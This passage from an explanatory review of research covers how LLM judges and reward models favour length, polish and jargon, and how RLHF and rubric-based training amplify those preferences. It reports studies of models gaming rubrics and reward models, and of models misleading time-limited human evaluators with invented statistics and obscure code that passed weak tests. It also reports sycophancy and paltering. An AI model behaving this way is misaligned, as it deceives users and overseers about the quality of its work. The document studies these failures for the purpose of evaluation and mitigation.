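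GPT-4o then produced two more versions of each pair. In the polished version, both answers had a more formal and authoritative tone but stayed about the same length. In the padded version, only the flawed answer changed. It became about twice as long and kept its error. The table shows how often each judge changed its verdict when the answers were polished, padded or put in the opposite order.

| Judge | Both answers polished | Flawed answer padded | Order reversed |
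|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7% | 12.2% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 15.9% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.5% | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9% | 34.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.4% | 41.4% | 19.1% |

Padding strongly affected some judges. GPT-4o picked the correct plain answer about nine times in ten, but it was right about both the plain and the padded version in only 62% of pairs, so most of its changed verdicts must have gone from right to wrong. The three judges that padding affected most are from 2024 and the four steadier ones are from 2025, so this weakness seems to be shrinking.

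The low figures for polish may understate how much judges reward it. As in Chen and Xiao's test of résumés, both texts in a pair got the same treatment, so an equal bonus for polish would cancel out. Detecting that bonus would require polishing only the flawed answer, just as Li and colleagues padded only the flawed answer.

The planted errors also provide some evidence about tone. GPT-4o created exaggerated claims by removing the hedges from correct answers, so that "this usually works" might become "this always works". All seven judges chose the properly qualified answer between 94% and 99% of the time, which suggests they don't simply prefer confidence. The AI reviewers of scientific papers described earlier did lean towards confident wording, but the hesitant and confident versions they read reported the same research. Judges may notice when confident wording makes a statement false,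 but still reward it when it doesn't. The seven judges also found exaggeration harder to spot when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the flawed answers, with accuracy on a smaller sample falling by 5 to 26 percentage points.

Judges had more trouble with missing conditions. Li and colleagues built a harder set of answer pairs in which the correct answer had a small blemish and the flawed one contained one or two extra true statements. In thirty of these pairs, the flawed answer left out something essential, such as who shouldn't take a drug. Five of the seven judges picked the correct answer in less than 40% of those thirty pairs, which is worse than chance. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that a little extra material can make an incomplete answer look complete.

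A judge that is consistent on ordinary answers can fail on answers designed to mislead it. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the better answer, whichever order the two were shown in, on 66.4% of the pairs in JudgeBench, a standard test. Its score fell to 15.6% on a version of the test designed to exploit judges' biases.

### The weight each judge gives to each quality

Two LLM judges may disagree because they assess the answers' attributes differently, or because they give the same attributes different weight. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *JudgeProfile*. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and had 21 judges choose the better answer in each pair. They also had every judge compare each pair on 87 attributes, including verbosity, formatting, fluency and factual accuracy, with a separate question for each attribute and each order of the two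 answers.

They then fitted a regression for each judge that predicts its choices from its own comparisons:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + ... + w₈₇d₈₇)))

Each d is 1 if the judge found more of that attribute in A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no consistent answer. Each w is the weight the judge appears to give the attribute, and b is a constant. A judge with a large positive weight on verbosity tends to choose the wordier answer even when the other 86 comparisons are the same.

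Cao and colleagues found that LLM judges agree far more often about length than about factual accuracy. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 96% of the time about which answer was wordier, compared with 86% for formatting, 74% for fluency and 64% for factual accuracy. These figures include only comparisons on which each judge gave the same reply whichever answer came first, which makes the judges look more consistent than they are. When the answers were shown in only one order, the judges agreed no more often about attributes than about the winner.

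The weights differed a good deal. Cao and colleagues refitted them for 19 of the judges using one shared set of comparisons, so that differences in what the judges saw could not affect the result. All 19 gave correctness a positive weight, but Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and Gemma 4 31B gave more to following instructions. In the original fits, the weight on verbosity varied 3.6 times as much between judges as it would have if they all had the same priorities. A leaderboard could therefore change its ranking simply by changing its judge. (The weights describe a judge's choices and needn't match how the model works inside. Verbosity also overlaps with attributes such as detail and depth, which makes its separate weight hard to interpret.)

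The datasets that developers use to check their judges differ even more. The more verbose answer is the labelled winner 79% of the time in Nectar, whose labels come from AI preferences, but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmarks. A judge that always picked the longer answer would score well on Nectar and badly on PPE Best-of-K. As with recruiters' ratings of polish, the labels alone can't show whether Nectar's long answers are better. A developer who checks judges only against Nectar might choose one that strongly favours length because it agrees with the labels.

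### Texts that try harder

A writer, human or AI, can also make a text look more impressive without being asked for anything specific. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Every prompt described a competition whose winner would earn funding for a children's hospital. Half also ended by urging the model to do its best. Panels of three small models, which didn't see the prompts, compared the results in both orders.

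The texts written after the urging won 76.8% of the comparisons that had a winner. They won 84.0% for essays, about 81% for abstracts and incident reports, and 61.8% for translations. They were also longer, by an average of 17 words for essays, 14 for abstracts and 66 for incident reports, and they contained more rare words, about 10 more per thousand in the essays and abstracts. Within each of these tasks, the panels tended to prefer longer texts and texts with rarer words.

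Some of the gain was probably real. Zhou and Ackerman had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare a sample of the texts without showing it which prompt had produced each one. It rated the urged essays as arguing in more depth and the urged incident reports as proposing more concrete actions, even after an adjustment for word count. Incident reports are more useful when they specify who will fix what. The panels were told to judge the essays only on the quality of the writing, so style was a legitimate criterion.

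But Gemini 2.5 Flash is also a language model and may have the same preferences as the panel. If it rates arguments as deeper when they use rare words, its agreement with the panel would not show that the essay was any better. No human readers compared the texts.

The translations are the best test, because a translator can't improve a text by adding arguments, and the original limits how long the translation should be. The urging helped least there. The qualities that both improved and were associated with the panels' votes were fluency and clear structure. Accuracy of terms, names and numbers was not among them, though the models may already have been getting most of those right. The identifiable part of the gain in translation was therefore mostly presentation, though fluency is part of translating well.

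A smaller change in the prompt had a similar effect. When a model was told it was a "world-class" essayist, its essays won 74.4% of comparisons against those it wrote when called "skilled". The number of rare words, which rose by about 7 per thousand, was the only individual feature that both clearly changed and correlated with the panel's votes, although many slight changes may have added up. When two prompts differed only in whether they promised a reward that the model had earlier ranked high or low, the texts were alike and the panels chose between them about evenly. So the panels seem to respond to something in the text. To find out how much of it is quality, researchers could urge models to try harder on questions with known answers and see whether they get more of them right.

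### Scores that barely followed length

Some judges show little sign of rewarding length. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks*, Mohanty, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to score answers to open questions about polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics. It scored each answer separately, from 1 to 7. The correlation between length and score was 0.03, 0.11 and 0.15 for the answers of three different models. Even at 0.15, length accounts for only about 2% of the variation in scores.

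The answers with the best scores were shorter on average than those that scored one point lower. GPT-5's answers averaged 92 words when they scored 7, 143 words when they scored 6 and 255 words when they scored 5. The pattern for the other two models was similar at the top, where answers that scored 7 were about half as long as those that scored 6.

Mohanty and colleagues also compared the judge with human raters on 250 questions. On their own test, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 to 0.79 with the human ratings, depending on which model had written the answers. Agreement was weaker on questions from other tests, where the judge scored GPT-4o's answers over a point higher than people did on a five-point scale. The judge was therefore reasonable but imperfect, and its errors on those other questions may have had nothing to do with length.

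This is good evidence that long answers don't automatically win, but it doesn't rule out a preference for length. Some questions have a short correct answer, such as the name of a compound, and a judge that recognises it will give a short reply full marks. That could hide a bonus for length on questions that need an explanation. Only a test that lengthens the same answer, as Li and colleagues' did, can isolate the effect of length. The subject may also matter, because a question about a polymer often has a definite answer that the judge can look for, whereas a judge comparing two persuasive essays has much less to assess apart from the writing.

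### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are a harder case, because nobody knows which one is right until someone has done the work. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals for experiments, discussed their disagreements with a partner and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the experts were confident and the scores were at least two points apart out of five. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best of the models they tested, picked the experts' favourite in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would do so in 77%.

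These figures don't show that the model was swayed by good writing. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote all the proposals, which probably made them more alike in style than proposals by different people would be. Baig and colleagues suggest instead, with some evidence, that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question the researchers set for it. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even the gap between 60% and chance is doubtful.

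There is better evidence that presentation would be a poor guide to such proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models propose research in four fields using only papers available up to 2025, and compared the proposals with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI rated the AI proposals below the published work. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for the research's chance of success. A judge that gave much weight to presentation would therefore rate the AI proposals closer to the published work than the experts did.

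## How reward models learn presentation and how training amplifies it

An LLM judge that overrates polish produces a bad ranking, but the same fault in a reward model has longer-lasting effects because developers use its scores to change how another model writes. In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward model learns from people's choices, and developers then adjust the main model over many rounds to give more of the answers that score well. Nobody reads most of the answers at this stage. A slight preference for bullet points among the raters can grow stronger in the reward model and lead the main model to use them in nearly everything it writes.

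### Five features in matched answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) traced how raters' judgments shape reward models' treatment of five features: length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). Sycophancy and vagueness are only partly matters of presentation, because they also change what an answer claims.

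For each feature they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write an answer. GPT-4o then rewrote the answer to add the feature, and rewrote that version to take the feature out again. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the two rewritten versions and set the original aside. Rewriting leaves traces of its own, and this way both versions had them. (The printed instruction for removing structure is identical to the one for removing flattery. This is probably a misprint, but if GPT-4o really received it, the structure pairs may not differ as intended.)

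Four reward models scored both versions. Three people also chose between the two versions, and the majority's choice counted. For vagueness, those three people were co-authors who knew what the study was testing. The last two columns of the table show the results, in percentage points, after Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models.

| Feature | Reward models preferred the version with it | People preferred it | Change in the reward models' preference | Change in disagreement with people |
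|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Vagueness | about 61% | far less often | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | −7.9 | +3.8 |

The reward models did more than copy human taste. When the rest of the answer stayed the same, people mostly rejected padding, jargon and vagueness. The reward models usually chose the padded and vague versions, and they chose jargon more than twice as often as people did. They disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. However, people liked lists about as much as the reward models did, and lists may well make an answer easier to use.

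The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one answer had the feature, raters chose the one with a list 65.5% of the time and the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Answers full of technical terms are often better informed, so raters may have chosen them for their knowledge while the reward models learned to reward the terms. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people judging the matched answers and +0.36 for the reward models.

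Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test whether changing the imbalance in the data would change the preference. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) comes closer to such a test. Adding biased comparisons to a balanced dataset gave a reward model a strong preference for certain formats, even though they made up less than 1% of the data. Models trained on the reward model's scores then exploited that preference.

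Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on comparisons in which neither answer originally had the feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, then trained the models to keep rejecting that answer. Training on 500 to 1,000 of these examples per feature weakened the models' preference for every feature, while scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

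Disagreement rose for two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models' original preference for these features was no stronger than people's, so weakening it moved it further from people's. The estimates are rough because there were about 100 pairs per feature. The 95% confidence intervals for both increases and for the improvement on length include zero, so only jargon and vagueness clearly improved.

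### How selection and training enlarge a preference

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have the main model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose it writes 16 answers, and each score is the sum of the answer's quality and its polish. Suppose also that quality and polish vary independently, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 random draws from such a distribution is on average 1.77 above the mean, so selecting on quality alone would raise quality by 1.77. Selecting on the combined score raises quality by only 1.25, and it raises polish, which does nothing for the user, by the same amount.

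The split depends on how much each one varies:

rise in quality = 1.77 × (variance of quality) / (standard deviation of the score)

On some questions, the model's answers are all about equally good or equally bad. If quality has a standard deviation of only 0.2, selection raises quality by 0.07 and polish by 1.73. Selection on quality alone would have raised quality by 0.35. The reward model is the same as before, but the answers now differ little in quality, so selection is based almost entirely on polish.

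This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the first example, the score rises by 2.50 but quality rises by only half that, so the score overstates the improvement. Polish also becomes misleading among the winning answers, because a winner with little polish must have won on quality. The correlation between quality and polish is zero among all the answers but about −0.54 among the winners.

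Quality still rises in both examples. It falls only if polish itself lowers quality, as when headings and disclaimers take up space the answer needed for its content. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 before this loss, and each unit of polish lowers quality by half a unit. The highest-scoring of 16 answers is then 0.69 below average in quality, although its score is 0.95 above average.

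Training changes the model itself, but the arithmetic is similar. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the reward model gives tidiness the same bonus of 0.4 as in the earlier example, which matches a 60% preference among raters, and half of the main model's answers are tidy before training. Training raises the share of tidy answers to 60% when β is 1, 88% when β is 5 and 98% when β is 10, even though the raters' preference is equally mild in all three cases.

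Shapira and colleagues studied agreement with a user's false beliefs, but their proofs apply to any feature of an answer. When training optimises weakly for the reward model's score, a behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it score higher on average. Strong optimisation can have the opposite effect, because a few answers with extreme scores then have a large influence.

They checked this on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set amplified the reward model's preference, good or bad, making agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

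### Wrong answers that convinced evaluators

The best-known experiment on this subject used models that are now very old. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. Programs earned a reward for passing the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

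Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgments. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often they approved of the model's work and how often they accepted wrong work.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
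|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The trained question-answering model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and supported them with invented statistics. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, so the students relied on tests, which the wrong programs often passed. So training can mislead evaluators by making work harder to read as well as by polishing it.

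In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original paper's code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but the program cut them to 482 during training, so the model usually couldn't have known the right answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to answer with the same letter almost every time. The reward models didn't see the passage at all, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded convincing.

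Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the question-answering experiments, using a newer model, supplying the full passage and letting the model reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the other question-answering experiment, the programming experiment or the tests with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long inputs is common practice and that they had withheld the passage to imitate a supervisor with no time to read it.

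The original results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but better evidence about an extreme case that resembles the second selection example. The model could do little to make its answers more accurate and the reward model couldn't check them, so persuasiveness was almost the only thing training could improve.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and several kinds of empty or misleading language. In a test called Marketplace, unverified claims rose by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8%, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, by 57.8%. In two other tests, the increases ranged from about 4% to 10%.

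The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a widely used model, that made it extremely sycophantic, to the point of encouraging a user who claimed to be God. Shapira and colleagues cite reports that attributed such lapses to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

### The argument in five steps

These findings fit into a larger argument about training on human judgments:

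1. Raters cannot fully see how good an answer is.
2. Where they cannot see quality, their choices follow presentation.
3. The reward model copies their choices.
4. Training raises presentation in every answer, good or bad.
5. Presentation then no longer helps anyone tell good answers from bad ones.

Developers can get more accurate evaluations by hiring experts and giving them time. Wen's evaluators misjudged over 40% of the answers even before the reward training, but the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had read the same passages without a time limit. For many tasks, then, the accuracy of evaluations depends on the developer's budget. Spending more helps less when the task is difficult for everyone, as with the AI safety proposals on which even experts often disagree.

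The second step is too simple. The people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, who had to explain each choice in writing, rejected jargon and padding more often than not, though they did favor lists. Hurried raters may behave differently, but a developer has to measure which way their preferences run.

### Rubrics in place of an overall impression

A developer can also replace overall comparisons between answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each question. A grader checks each answer against the list, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. In theory this leaves less room for a general impression of polish, but the grader is usually another language model, and rubrics have weaknesses of their own.

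Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they had three leading models check the criteria for which the small model had just begun to get credit. With the weak grader, the share of this new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

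Both graders wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when they could infer a point missing from the answer, and when the answer contained only a related point. Each kind of mistake made up about a third of the 53,447 errors.

A stronger grader solved only part of the problem. After it was used to train a model on medical questions, three judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer 85.8% of the time, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model's answer 78.4% of the time. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and concision by 2.91.

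Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics are the cause, because 90.2% of their weight rewards an answer for including something. Suppose a medical rubric gives points for naming a drug, stating a dose, advising a visit to the doctor and using clear headings. An answer that does all four can get full marks even if the dose is wrong. Listing every way an answer could be wrong, bloated or beside the point is much harder than listing what it should contain. A model trained on this kind of rubric learns to include every item on the list.

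This explanation rests on correlations. The judges were also language models, with their own biases, and no person compared the answers as a whole. Still, the three judges' ratings matched in direction on every change, and better grading roughly halved the decline in overall quality.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked the decline during training. They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and checked the results on other questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much to run. On medical questions, the scores from both graders rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2% and began to fall while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. By then every science answer ran to the maximum length, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

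To counter this, they left out a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that a trick that satisfied one criterion would not always be rewarded. With about half the criteria missing, the average score Claude gave late in training was 30.1% instead of 28.2% on medicine and 57.4% instead of 50.4% on science. The largest model's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, so the method slowed the decline but did not stop it. Because Claude also graded with rubrics, its scores could reveal a lenient grader but not a badly designed rubric.

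*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a grader to study how training exploits them. Overall, the evidence from 2026 supports rubrics only when the grader is strong and the criteria penalise errors and padding. With a weak grader and a list of things to include, rubrics mostly replace a bias towards polish with a bias towards completeness.

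### Machine checks and limits on drift

The third step of the argument doesn't apply if no human choices go into the reward. A program can check the answer to a sum or run tests on code without giving points for tidy writing, but most letters, essays and pieces of advice have no such test. Shapira and colleagues argue that if such a reward still favours bad answers, the developer has specified the check wrongly. That can easily happen, as when the automated check on Wen and colleagues' programs ran only two simple tests and the model learned to pass them without solving the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the programs and answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

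To counter the fourth step, developers usually penalise the model for drifting too far from where it started. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, a stronger drift penalty means a smaller β. This prevents extremes, since a β of 1 produced 60% tidy answers and a β of 10 produced 98%. But if quality and polish vary independently and follow normal distributions, training raises each of them by β times its variance. When quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 and polish has one of 1, polish gains 25 times as much as quality at any β, so a stronger drift penalty shrinks both gains in the same proportion. Lamparth and colleagues used a drift penalty, and their length penalty still made a model overconfident.

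Limiting the amount of training makes more sense when quality rises first and falls later. Yang and colleagues' medical model was at its best around step 240, but only the expensive judge showed this. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest scores. The training grader's scores kept rising almost to the end.

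### When every answer is polished

The fifth step omits an advantage of uniform polish. If all 16 answers in the selection example are equally polished, the score depends on quality alone, and choosing the best one raises quality by the full 1.77. Readers lose something only if polish used to indicate quality. In that case, they can no longer treat clumsy writing as a warning of a careless answer, much as clients on Freelancer.com could no longer identify good programmers by their tailored proposals.

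The mistakes that remain after training may also be harder to find. Wen's student evaluators often began by looking for common errors, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these, so its wrong programs looked sounder. Readers who know that polish is now worthless as a clue can ignore it, but they still have to check the substance, which takes time that the raters didn't have.

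### Scoring people instead of models

An employer could use a reward model to score 16 job applications and interview the person with the highest score. The same arithmetic applies, so the employer gets 1.25 units of quality instead of 1.77, but now the loss falls on a rejected applicant. Someone with a quality of 2 and a polish of −1 loses to someone with a quality of 0.5 and a polish of 1. A chatbot user who gets a polished but mediocre answer can ask again, but a rejected applicant usually has no second chance and may never learn why they were rejected.

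Developers can retrain a model that has learned unwanted behaviour from its reward, but they don't control how applicants change their own writing. The easiest way for applicants to do so is to use a chatbot, which may already have gone through thousands of rounds of training to score well with a similar system. People who write their own applications then compete with text that a developer has in effect optimised for the scorer.

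Reward models may also unintentionally penalize people for expressing uncertainty. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. The models' accuracy in choosing a correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began by admitting that the writer was not entirely sure. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. A claimant who writes "I think the hearing is on the 14th" might therefore get a lower score for being honest about their uncertainty.

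A longer answer can get a higher or lower score, depending on the reward model. Fein and colleagues lengthened correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model became more likely to choose the correct solutions over wrong ones, while several newer models became less likely to, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the earlier preference for length. The models' scores also depended on how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models. People's letters, with their misspellings and digressions, may resemble none of those styles, and these tests don't show how a reward model would score them.

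The benefits office has a further problem. Training depends only on the differences between scores for answers to the same question, so scores for answers to different questions may not be on the same scale. If the office scores one person's reply about rent and another's about a missed appointment, it can't assume that the higher score means greater need, even if the reward model has no bias towards good writing. An employer who asks every applicant the same question avoids this problem.

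## Removing a presentation bias and checking that it is gone

The benefits office could try to remove its model's preference for good writing by changing the messages before the model reads them, editing the model itself or adjusting its scores. AI developers can also change how they train the AI writer. Many of these remedies weaken the bias they target, but finding out what else they have changed is harder.

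### Rewriting the case or extracting the facts

The office could have a language model rewrite every message in one plain style before another model ranks it. Even the well-written messages would have to be rewritten, because rewriting leaves traces of its own.

A rewrite can add facts as well as correct spelling. "Lost job march" might become "I was made redundant in March", which adds a reason the writer didn't give, and the reason for losing a job can affect a claim. A rewrite can also remove signs of distress or urgency, as happened with Priest's complaints and the romanised health messages. A cautious office would keep the original and flag the message if either version showed such signs, though this would produce more false alarms.

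Alternatively, a model could extract a short list of facts from each message, such as the months of rent owed and the date of any hearing, and the office could rank people on those alone. The ranking model would then never receive the original spelling. But officials would have to decide in advance which facts matter, so a claimant who mentions running out of insulin gets no credit if the list has no place for it. Extraction may also fail more often on badly written messages. If the rent field is left blank because the extraction model can't read "2 mnths behind", the claimant is still penalized for poor spelling.

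Extraction is at least easy to check. The office can run both versions of a matched pair through the extractor and compare the results field by field. It can also send the extracted fields to the claimant to correct.

Neither remedy corrects the labels. If clerks favoured good writers, a model trained on their decisions may learn to favour facts that are more common among good writers, such as a long spell with one employer.

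### Editing the reward model

A reward model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and calculates the score from them. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to length. They gave the model short and long versions of correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaged the activations for each version and took the difference. Scaled to a length of 1, this difference is a *probe*, p. When the model scores a new text with activations h, the method removes the part of h that lies along the probe:

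new h = h − α(p·h)p

The product p·h measures how far the text lies in the direction of length, and α sets how much of that to remove. For example, if there were only two activations, with a probe p = (1, 0) and a text h = (3, 2), full removal (α = 1) would leave (0, 2). This method doesn't require retraining the model or working out exactly how its scores depend on length.

The method narrowed the gap in accuracy between short and long correct answers. In an older reward model that scored long answers higher, the correlation between length and score on a broader test, RewardBench2, fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on that test across all five reward models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues also used the edited models to choose the best of 64 answers to each question. The chosen answers to mathematics problems were right 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%. On general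 questions, the length-controlled win rate rose for four of the five reward models, but this test used a new probe built from similar questions.

The right removal strength varies from model to model. Another test measured whether reward models preferred statements of high confidence mainly on questions where they could identify the right answer. Removing the directions linked to confidence at full strength raised the correlation between this preference and the ability to identify the right answer from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removal at half strength left the second model's correlation at 0.35. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation fell to about zero in both models.

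Fein and colleagues could not use this method to reduce sycophancy (agreement with users who were wrong) without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. They suspect that the preference for particular language models' styles is also hard to separate from useful information.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, identified the neurons in reward models whose activity rises or falls most closely with five features: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold type. When the model scores an answer, their method sets those neurons to their median values, so their activity is the same for every answer. The edit affected 1.7% of the neurons in a small reward model, GRM, and less than 0.1% in a larger one, FsfairX.

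The benefits were small. Accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of the same test, rose by less than 0.2 percentage points in both models. When the right answer had fewer paragraphs than the wrong one, accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Language models trained on the edited models' choices did slightly better in most comparisons, but other language models judged those comparisons.

For FsfairX, a simple length penalty raised accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1% when the shorter answer was right and lowered it from 95.1% to 93.5% when the longer answer was right. Editing the neurons barely changed accuracy in either case.

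### When a length penalty changes something else

Lamparth and colleagues define a mitigation as a change that makes the score depend less on one chosen feature, as measured on a fixed set of answers. The standard version subtracts the feature's estimated contribution:

new score = old score − g × feature

Regressing the scores on all the measured features gives g. If the score rises by 0.3 points for each extra hundred words among answers alike in every other measured feature, then g is 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 points per hundred words from each score stops the score from rising with length among those answers.

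Lamparth and colleagues tested the effect of such a correction by training Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, against a leading public reward model. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each version four times. They measured the length of the trained models' answers and tested the models on multiple-choice questions and on trivia questions that the models had to answer in their own words. The models also gave a probability that each trivia answer was right.

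| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 71% | 65% |

With the penalty, the gap between stated confidence and trivia accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, mostly because accuracy fell. Confidence rose by only 4 points. Training without a penalty left both close to their original levels, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this and called the penalty a success.

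The size of the loss is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy under the larger penalty runs from 29% to 52%, but all of it is below the interval for the models without a penalty. The smaller penalty's effect on accuracy could be due to chance.

Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, because the correction reduces one bias and training then exploits another. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedges add words, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. The experiment doesn't directly test that explanation or establish why accuracy fell, and it covers only one small language model and one reward model.

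Shinoda and colleagues found a milder example when they trained Google's Gemma 2 on GRM's choices, with and without a length penalty. The penalty made Gemma 2's answers 22% shorter but raised the average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.66. When FsfairX made the choices, the penalty did not change the number of exclamation marks.

### Why fixed answers cannot settle the question

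Developers often check a correction on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, however many features it covers. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer.

The proof uses cases that look identical in the test but turn out differently in training. Suppose a reward model's score is length + confidence + quality, and users care only about quality. In the test answers, the three are unrelated. The developer subtracts length, leaving confidence + quality. Every test then shows that length no longer affects the score and that nothing else has changed.

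The result of training depends on a different set of answers, those written by the model being trained. If that model's longer answers tend to be less confident, rewarding length also made its answers less confident, and removing the reward raises their confidence. Removing it lowers quality if the model's longer answers tend to be better.

In the idealised training formula that Shapira and colleagues use, if β and the variance of each feature are both 1, removing the reward for length changes every other feature by the negative of its correlation with length. The table adapts the proof to four models that differ only in these correlations.

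| Model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in length | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident ones |
| C | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

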